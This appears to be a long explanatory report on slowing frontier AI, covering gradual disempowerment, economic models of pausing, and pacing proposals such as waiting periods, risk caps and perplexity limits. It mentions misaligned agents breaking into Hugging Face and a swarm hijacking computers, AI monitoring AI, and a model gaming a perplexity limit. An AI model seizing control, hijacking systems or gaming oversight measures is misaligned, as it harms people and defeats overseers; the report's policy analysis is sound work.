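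Leaders of AI companies publicly reject handing control to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also rejected a handover, but thought that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path" (Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*). On 30 November OpenAI went further, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control over the future (post summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

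Five days earlier, Axios had reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei replied that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He accused his critics of confusing government by AI with AI's more mundane ability to do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

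Amodei's distinction is fair as an answer to Axios, but Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that it holds over time. On their account, officials hand over the drafting of one regulation, then the choice of which cases to investigate, without anyone deciding to hand over government. Each step is as prosaic as a self-driving car. Altman seems to recognise this. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said that companies had to guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control, and against competitive pressure.

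In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) believes the executives when they say they don't want a handover, but thinks they have no plan to avoid one. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or would soon fall apart. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes, more hopefully, that people use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz notes that even this needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" was gloomier, writing that whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up hastening the arrival of advanced AI and giving more of itself over to AI.

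These statements mainly show what executives want the public to hear. Anthropic, meanwhile, was delegating more and more of its own research to Claude. Still, the debate began without any catastrophe, which is some evidence against the claim that this route provokes no alarm. But it also began during the fastest progress on record, so it can't show that people would have objected if the same change had taken 30 years.

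### Signs that it is under way

A useful measure of disempowerment has to distinguish it from ordinary automation, which also replaces human work. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. The table combines some of their measures with others that follow from the argument.

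| Measure | Ordinary automation | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work as a share of output | Stays near 60% | Falls for years while output grows |
| Openings for newcomers | Fewer in some occupations, more in others | Fewer in nearly all |
| Major business decisions | People make them and sometimes overrule AI advice | AI makes them, and managers rarely overrule it |
| New laws | Legislators can explain what they voted for | Legislators need AI to tell them what a law does |
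| Taking work back from AI | Expensive but possible | Nobody left knows how to do the work |

One bad year on any of these measures would be weak evidence of gradual disempowerment, and no single measure would be enough. A recession can cut job openings everywhere, and some statutes were incomprehensible long before AI. It would be much harder to find another explanation if several measures worsened together for years in countries with different policies.

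Some measures also give earlier warning than others. Labour's share of output may hardly change until late, for the same reason that wages may rise before they collapse. But an organisation can already test whether it can take its work back from AI, for instance by switching off its AI in one department for a week and recording what stops. AI companies' own research needs a similar check, and the safety group Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how much of it the companies have automated. Slow progress gives organisations more years to run such tests, but they need to start while they still employ people who remember how to do the work.

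## When slowing down lowers risk and when it raises it: economic models

A decade of slow AI progress gives researchers time to make AI safer if they use it well, but it also gives people time to lose influence by handing their work to AI. Economists have tried to work out which effect is larger, using models in which danger accumulates over time. They reach very different conclusions, mostly because they assume different things about what else speeds up when AI does.

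### A small model

Suppose AI takes T months to cross a fixed range of capability, for example from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Three other quantities determine the danger.

- D is the total step hazard of the crossing, which is the same however long it takes.
- h is the state hazard for each month of the crossing.
- s is the monthly rate at which safety knowledge cuts both hazards, so that after t months they are e^(−st) times what they would have been. (In the section on alignment research, s meant how much safety research had sped up.)

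If capability grows evenly, the step hazard comes to D/T a month, and the total hazard at month t is (D/T + h) × e^(−st). Adding this up over the crossing gives the cumulative hazard

H = (D/T + h) × (1 − e^(−sT)) / s

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If nobody learns anything, s is zero and H is simply D + hT.

The table uses D = 1 and h = 0.02. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how dangerous AI is.

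| Rate of learning (s) | Knowledge halves the hazard every | Risk if the crossing takes 18 months | Risk if it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 74% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 23 months | 65% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 7 months | 47% | 37% |

Without learning, a crossing that takes twice as long has the same step hazard and twice the state hazard, so slowing down raises the risk. With fast learning it lowers the risk, because more of the crossing happens after researchers have made it safer. Doubling the crossing time helps whenever s is greater than

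ln(1 + 2hT/D) / T

which is about 0.03 here. If the state hazard were 0.005 a month, a rate of 0.009 would be enough, and if it were 0.05, researchers would need 0.057. Slowing down therefore works best when most of the danger comes from advancing and people learn quickly.

Slowing progress also has diminishing returns. With s at 0.1, a ten-year crossing still carries a 25% risk, and the risk stays at 18% or more however slow the crossing is, because state hazard accumulates before researchers have learned much.

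### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same two hazards in a more detailed model of an AI company. A regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a cap and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed. The idea of a cap comes from one of the AI Futures Project's four pacing options, and the limit on delay is there because a rival could overtake the company. The regulator has to choose the rules without knowing how productive safety research is.

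The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. The company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets 50% and safety research 5%. We can work out whether the regulator can keep both promises with a short calculation.

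1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If the company spends all its computing power on safety, and safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.
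4. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.

Gan's way of keeping both promises is "learn, then replay". For a year the company uses all its computing power for safety and doesn't advance its models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, which is 21% above the minimum that any rule needs. At that productivity the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

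The 8% and the 75% rest on judgements, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75%, the number of companies (three) and the year of available delay from the AI Futures Project. He also took its judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, treated that regime as a twelve-month pause, and worked out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The required rate is 0.086 a month, nearly three times the break-even rate in the small model. So the finding that delay is very effective comes largely from the project's judgement that a strict safety regime would work.

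Gan notes that others expect much less danger. A group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for comparable outcomes. He repeated the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The required productivity was the same each time, but only because he lowered the cap along with the risk.

The plan also depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

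### Pausing early or late

A company with only one year to spare for pausing has to decide when to use it. In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by the safety knowledge gained that month times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard during the pause. At the start, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16, a pause increases cumulative hazard, because the company's current AI is already dangerous and little of the transition remains.

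The best time for a year-long pause is therefore at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if the company moves the freed computing power into safety research. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time is about the ninth month, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

Bostrom puts more weight on pausing after AGI exists. Before then, safety researchers can only study weaker systems. Once AGI exists, he expects a "safety windfall", because they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their research. Safety progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and then slow. He therefore often recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts a few months or years.

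This advice assumes that developers can study an AGI safely before they launch it. In Bostrom's basic models the danger from AI comes at launch, whereas in Gan's it builds up every month a model exists. The Hugging Face break-in supports Gan's assumption, since it involved a model that had never been public. In a version where the world becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches, Bostrom favours a shorter pause.

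### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's results also depend on counting only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it cured ageing. On these assumptions, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence only extends their remaining lives to 60 years instead of curing ageing.

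The effect on timing is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose the risk of launching is p and falls at a rate r each year through safety work, while a fraction m of what the planner wants to protect is lost each year. Waiting is worthwhile while

r × p > m × (1 − p)

A planner who cares about people alive today can set m at 2.5%, since those people have about 40 years left. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would use the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, often put at 0.1%. The table starts from a launch risk of 50%.

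| Yearly rate at which safety work cuts the risk (r) | Best wait if m is 2.5% | Best wait if m is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 170 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years |

In his fuller models, Bostrom found that when only living people count, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour launching early. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. When only humanity's survival counts, slow progress can justify waiting for generations.

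Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a preface that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that a full judgement about timing would need to consider it. He also warns in the paper that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### Why faster growth can lower the total

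Trammell and Aschenbrenner look at all technology over centuries. In their simplest model, the danger at any time depends only on the level of technology, so all of it is state hazard. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and so reduces the total risk. This helps only if the yearly danger eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because even a small yearly danger makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. They give the example of a world sent back to 1924, which would be safer at first but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

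They expect danger to rise at first, while societies are too poor to want to pay for safety, and to fall eventually, because richer societies value extra consumption less and so give up more of it for safety. Survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than in inverse proportion to income. In their illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival, and a sudden ten-year leap forward raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

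The effect of speed on step hazard depends on how much the monthly danger rises when technology advances faster. Doubling the speed halves the time technology takes to cross any range. If the monthly danger also doubles, the total danger is unchanged. If the monthly danger quadruples, for example because simultaneous experiments make each other harder to control, the total doubles. Policy can change how much the danger rises with speed. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens protects against ten risky experiments as easily as one, but safety equipment has to be in every laboratory, so faster research needs more of it.

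In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They also say the safest rate can have an upper limit when danger rises faster than the pace of experiments, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on governments responding reasonably well and on remedies speeding up along with dangers. Vaccine trials, for example, would not speed up in this way. Faster AI research alone also makes models more capable without making societies much richer at first. They accept that a bad enough policy failure can reverse their result. They also say the result isn't an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

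In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter raised an AI-specific objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. More people and computing power may help build an unsafe AGI more than a safe one, because unsafe work is easier to split into parts that can be done in parallel. Economic growth would then raise the risk even if it increased spending on both safe and unsafe work.

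### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In his 2016 model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. In his 2024 model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and he asks how long people should keep running it. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

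In a simplified model, the best time to stop AI depends heavily on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile only while people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that Americans valued it at about five times in 2019, and the ratio rises as people get richer. If the value of an extra dollar falls in inverse proportion to income, the ratio takes 50 years to reach ten, and the cumulative chance of extinction by then is 39%. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square of income, the ratio reaches ten in six years, and the cumulative chance is 6%.

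*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern for extinction risk that rises as the economy grows. When extra consumption loses its value quickly, a planner accepts very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption does. Bostrom's thresholds are so high for the same reason.

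In Jones's model the yearly risk never falls, so waiting doesn't make AI any safer. The model is therefore useful for deciding whether to start or when to stop, but not very useful for deciding whether to go slower.

### Adopting slowly while learning

In 2024 work that Gan cites, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman distinguish how fast a technology improves from how fast people adopt it. In their model, society learns about the technology's harms over time, so adoption should start slowly and speed up as the evidence becomes reassuring. If the harm grows with the technology's power, faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because a mistake would do more damage.

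For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has a serious flaw that would become apparent within a year. Using the system throughout the economy would bring benefits worth 5 in that year and cause losses of 100 if the flaw appeared. A society that uses it in only a fifth of the economy gives up benefits worth 4 and avoids an expected loss of 8, so it is better off waiting to use the system more widely.

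Waiting helps here because people discover the flaw while most of the economy can still do without the system. Such early discovery is plausible for a faulty medical chatbot, but less so for gradual disempowerment, where the harm may appear only once nearly everyone depends on AI. Slow adoption also doesn't help with harm that occurs before release.

### Why companies may go too fast anyway

A company might accept all of these arguments for delay and still hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership, where a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. They complete the crossing in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

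Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, and the company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's main case, removing competition for the market closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figure falls to 69%. In both cases, removing competition closes less of the gap if he removes the shared danger first.

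The size of the contest's effect depends partly on an assumption. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, calculated that the other motives could explain little of that, and attributed the rest to the contest. Companies might also race because they think the danger is much lower than 75%, in which case the contest would explain less.

In the model, restraint by one company helps little. If one slows to the jointly chosen pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. A company that halves its spending on capability research delays its own arrival only from 18 months to about 22, because its total computing power keeps growing. Audits don't remove the motive to hurry, so Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the pace unchanged. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would lower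 the risk only to about 54%.

In the model, if all companies published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the jointly chosen pace because none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

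### Different routes, different rates of learning

Each route to catastrophe has a different mix of state and step hazard, so reducing the danger during a delay takes a different kind of work for each.

| Route | Main hazards | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A step with each stronger model, plus a state hazard from models already in use | Alignment research and monitoring |
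| Cyber misuse | A step when attackers get a new ability, then a state hazard until someone fixes the flaws | Patching and replacement of old machines |
| Biological misuse | Mostly a state hazard once the tools are public | DNA screening, vaccines |
| Seizure of power | A step when one group pulls far ahead | Audits, laws and shared access to strong models |
| War | A state hazard for as long as the rivalry lasts | Agreements and ways to communicate in a crisis |
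| Gradual disempowerment | A state hazard that may grow each year | Rules on what people may delegate, and retained skills |

The small model fits seizure of power worst, because it leaves out the gap between the leading group and everyone else. For the other routes, the effect of slowing down depends on whether people reduce the danger faster than it accumulates. For gradual disempowerment, s could even be negative if people lose the skills and influence they need to correct the problem. With s at −0.02 and the other numbers unchanged, doubling the crossing time raises the risk from 81% to 92%. A general slowdown could therefore make loss of control less likely while making people more dependent on the AI they already have.

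Nobody has measured s, even for loss of control, the route that safety researchers have studied most. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guessed that superintelligence built then would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That corresponds to an s of about 0.0024 a month, roughly 1/36 of the rate Gan derived. In the small model, doubling the crossing time lowers the risk from 50% to 41% at Gan's rate, but raises it from 74% to 81% at the 2022 rate.

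The 2022 report still favours delay when it compares AI with natural disasters and nuclear war, because it treats state hazard as tiny. For nuclear war, it uses a figure of about 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe. Waiting then adds so little danger that even slow learning justifies it. According to the report, the strongest case for hurrying is that a well-behaved superintelligence might make other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, safer. Two people who agree about how fast alignment research works can therefore disagree about delay if one expects waiting to be more dangerous.

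Regulators have to act before anyone settles these numbers. Gan points out that a fixed division of computing power makes the length of the delay predictable but leaves the danger dependent on how well safety research goes. A cap on danger makes the danger predictable but the delay uncertain, because a company whose safety research goes badly has to wait longer. He also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who find that a speed limit that adapts as people learn about a technology's dangers gives the best worst-case guarantee.

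## Proposals to slow the frontier, 2023 to 2026

Most proposals to slow AI try to bind several developers at once, because a company that slows down alone achieves little, as Gan's model illustrates. Supporters now use the term "pacing" for deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows without stopping it permanently. The proposals differ in what they limit, who checks compliance, and what has to happen before the limit is lifted.

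### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pause pledge

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter did not define "more powerful" or name an inspector, and the pause could have ended after six months even if AI had not become safer. No major developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

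In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people very effectively. He says that slowing down to study them felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the passage. They did not name a rate or a way to measure it.

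In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever their abilities outran the safeguards the policy required. The pause would last until the safeguards existed, so its length depended on how long they took to develop. But Anthropic judged both the abilities and the safeguards, and it could rewrite the policy, as it did in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close, so a pledge that one company makes alone is likely to fail then.

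In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties, according to Scientific American. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The newsletter Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

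### From the employees' letter to five principles for a law

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked for the means to slow down but did not say how fast AI should progress.

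Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had changed his mind since 2023 for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also now saw a use for the extra time, because current models are good subjects for alignment research. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

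He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

On 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies.

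1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, much as some banks admit resident supervisors.
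4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no levels.

The first three principles mainly let outsiders see what companies are doing. The waiting period is the most concrete measure for slowing development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it stops each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. The AI Futures Project has suggested a similar rule with a much longer wait of nine months.

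A simple calculation shows how much such a rule would restrict a company. Suppose the company always has a newer model than the one it may use for research. The table gives the percentage by which the permitted model's time horizon is shorter than the newest model's.

| Wait | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 27% |
| 60 days | 29% | 74% |
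| 90 days | 40% | 87% |
| 9 months | 79% | 99.8% |

The rule tightens automatically as progress speeds up. As the AI Futures Project points out, people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly can therefore accept the rule without giving up much. The calculation assumes that a longer horizon makes a model more useful for research, which is only roughly true. It also assumes that companies respect the exemption for safety work, although much research advances both safety and capabilities.

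### What Anthropic has done, and who can check

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident caused the delay and that he wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by about 27% in six weeks.

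The company has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. According to Diario TI, it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company can end them when it likes. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, by contrast, mostly followed incidents or warnings about a particular model.

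Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The best outside evidence for the delay is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, so the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The 14-day rule has no comparable support, because Amodei does not say that anyone will check it or publish a record of which projects used the new model.

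Amodei's answer to this problem is embedded evaluators, which could work if companies gave them enough access, but so far companies have not. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between capability and safety research. An auditor would need that figure to enforce some of the strictest proposals. Mowshowitz praised the commitment to embedded evaluators, but he thinks companies are falling short of it partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

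### Four ways to pace American developers

The AI Futures Project published its options within about a week of the employees' letter and described them as tentative. It would start with the simplest option and work towards the most demanding, choosing only one of the two middle options.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could still make existing models cheaper to run but could not train new ones.

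Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. A company might have to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish their safety results and most of the code. Any capability research hidden in the safety share would then help every competitor at the company's expense. But a company won't test its best secret methods in public, so the published safety work may be less relevant to its real models. For that reason, the safety share would start at 5% and rise later.

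Limiting capability research to a fixed share of computing power does not hold the pace steady, because the total keeps growing. The project assumes that spillovers from safety research are worth another 5%, so capability research would effectively get 10%. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability research gets 50%, and computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, 10% of the total after about 14 months would be as much computing power as 50% was at the start. The project accepts that fixed shares gain most of their time early, when models are weaker and the time is worth less.

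The nine-month rule is the alternative to minimum shares. It would slow research, and would probably also give the public each model before the company can use it to build the next. That would reverse the present order and give institutions more time to adapt.

The project's preferred option is a cap on risk. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would require each company to keep that risk below a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then go faster when they had strong evidence of safety. They would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods, which a simple speed limit doesn't reward. The project admits that 1% is enormous, since American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

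The total risk also depends on how long the cap stays in force. Three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk for 18 months together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rule stretches the same transition to 30 months, the chance rises to 60%. To keep the total near the project's target of 40% over 30 months, regulators would have to cut the monthly cap to about 0.6%.

The risk cap depends most on trustworthy officials. Assessors can disagree in good faith, companies will press them for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are easier to check and apply equally to everyone.

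The project would begin aggressive pacing around the time companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start pacing now. IFP also prefers a limit that starts only when automated research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would then have to shift resources to spreading AI's benefits or making further automation safer.

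### Perplexity as a shared gauge

Each of these limits needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. Afterwards, in post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to turn the predictor into an assistant. Perplexity measures how good the predictor is. Suppose testers take N tokens that were not in the training data, and that the model gave the i-th of them a probability of p_i before seeing it. Then

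log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI measured the scores below on held-out data from its own codebase, and they come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The accounts of what models could do come partly from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

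| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | About 2.0 | Expected new abilities, not yet known |

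The differences look small, but they accumulate with every token. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Perplexity has two advantages over the computing thresholds in current laws. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, as a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. A developer can also measure it during training, before anybody uses the model.

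Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity that none will go below until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for lowering the limit is a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit. He expects a rush of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and doubts that AI will speed up monitoring work enough to keep pace. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. He also did not say who would judge whether a developer had met the condition.

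Perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Over that period METR's 50% time horizon rose roughly 70-fold, from about five minutes to 5.9 hours. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would hardly have restrained OpenAI until GPT-5.3. Pretraining has since improved quickly, so a limit would restrain developers more now.

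Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into post-training.

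Comparing companies is also difficult, since each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly a measurement artefact. A shared test set would make comparisons easier but would not prevent cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, also think that current pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman researchers through post-training alone. They still support the limit as a first standard that developers can improve.

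On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and the company asked every frontier developer to join its promise never to give up human control. Unlike the perplexity proposal, the post does not yet specify anything to measure, and Tech Trenches notes that it contains no threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

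| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | When it lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Not named | After at least six months |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026 | Its own scaling | Anthropic | When safeguards were ready |
| Pause on frontier training | All frontier training | Auditors or officials | When better rules are ready |
| Minimum computing shares | Computing for capability research | Embedded auditors | Adjusted as tests show the pace |
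| Nine-month rule | AI used in AI research | Embedded auditors | For each model, after nine months |
| Risk cap | Estimated monthly danger | Independent assessors | When a company shows that going faster is safe |
| Waiting period in law | New models used in AI research | A qualified agency | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
| Perplexity limit | Quality of pretraining | Not named | When monitoring reaches a milestone |

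### Does a slowdown store up a jump?

A limit on AI can leave an overhang of unused computing power or know-how, which developers could use all at once when the limit ends. If a six-month pause stops training but not chip-making or research into algorithms, the first model trained afterwards could be far more capable than the last one trained before the pause. People would then face a single large change, when they might have been able to adapt to several smaller ones.

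*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) gives the most developed version of this argument and reconstructs OpenAI's thinking. It holds that a slow takeoff is safer because researchers can study each generation before the next arrives. It argues that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AI arrives early, while there is less spare computing power and only a few fairly cautious Western companies have to cooperate. It also argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time before takeoff to make takeoff longer.

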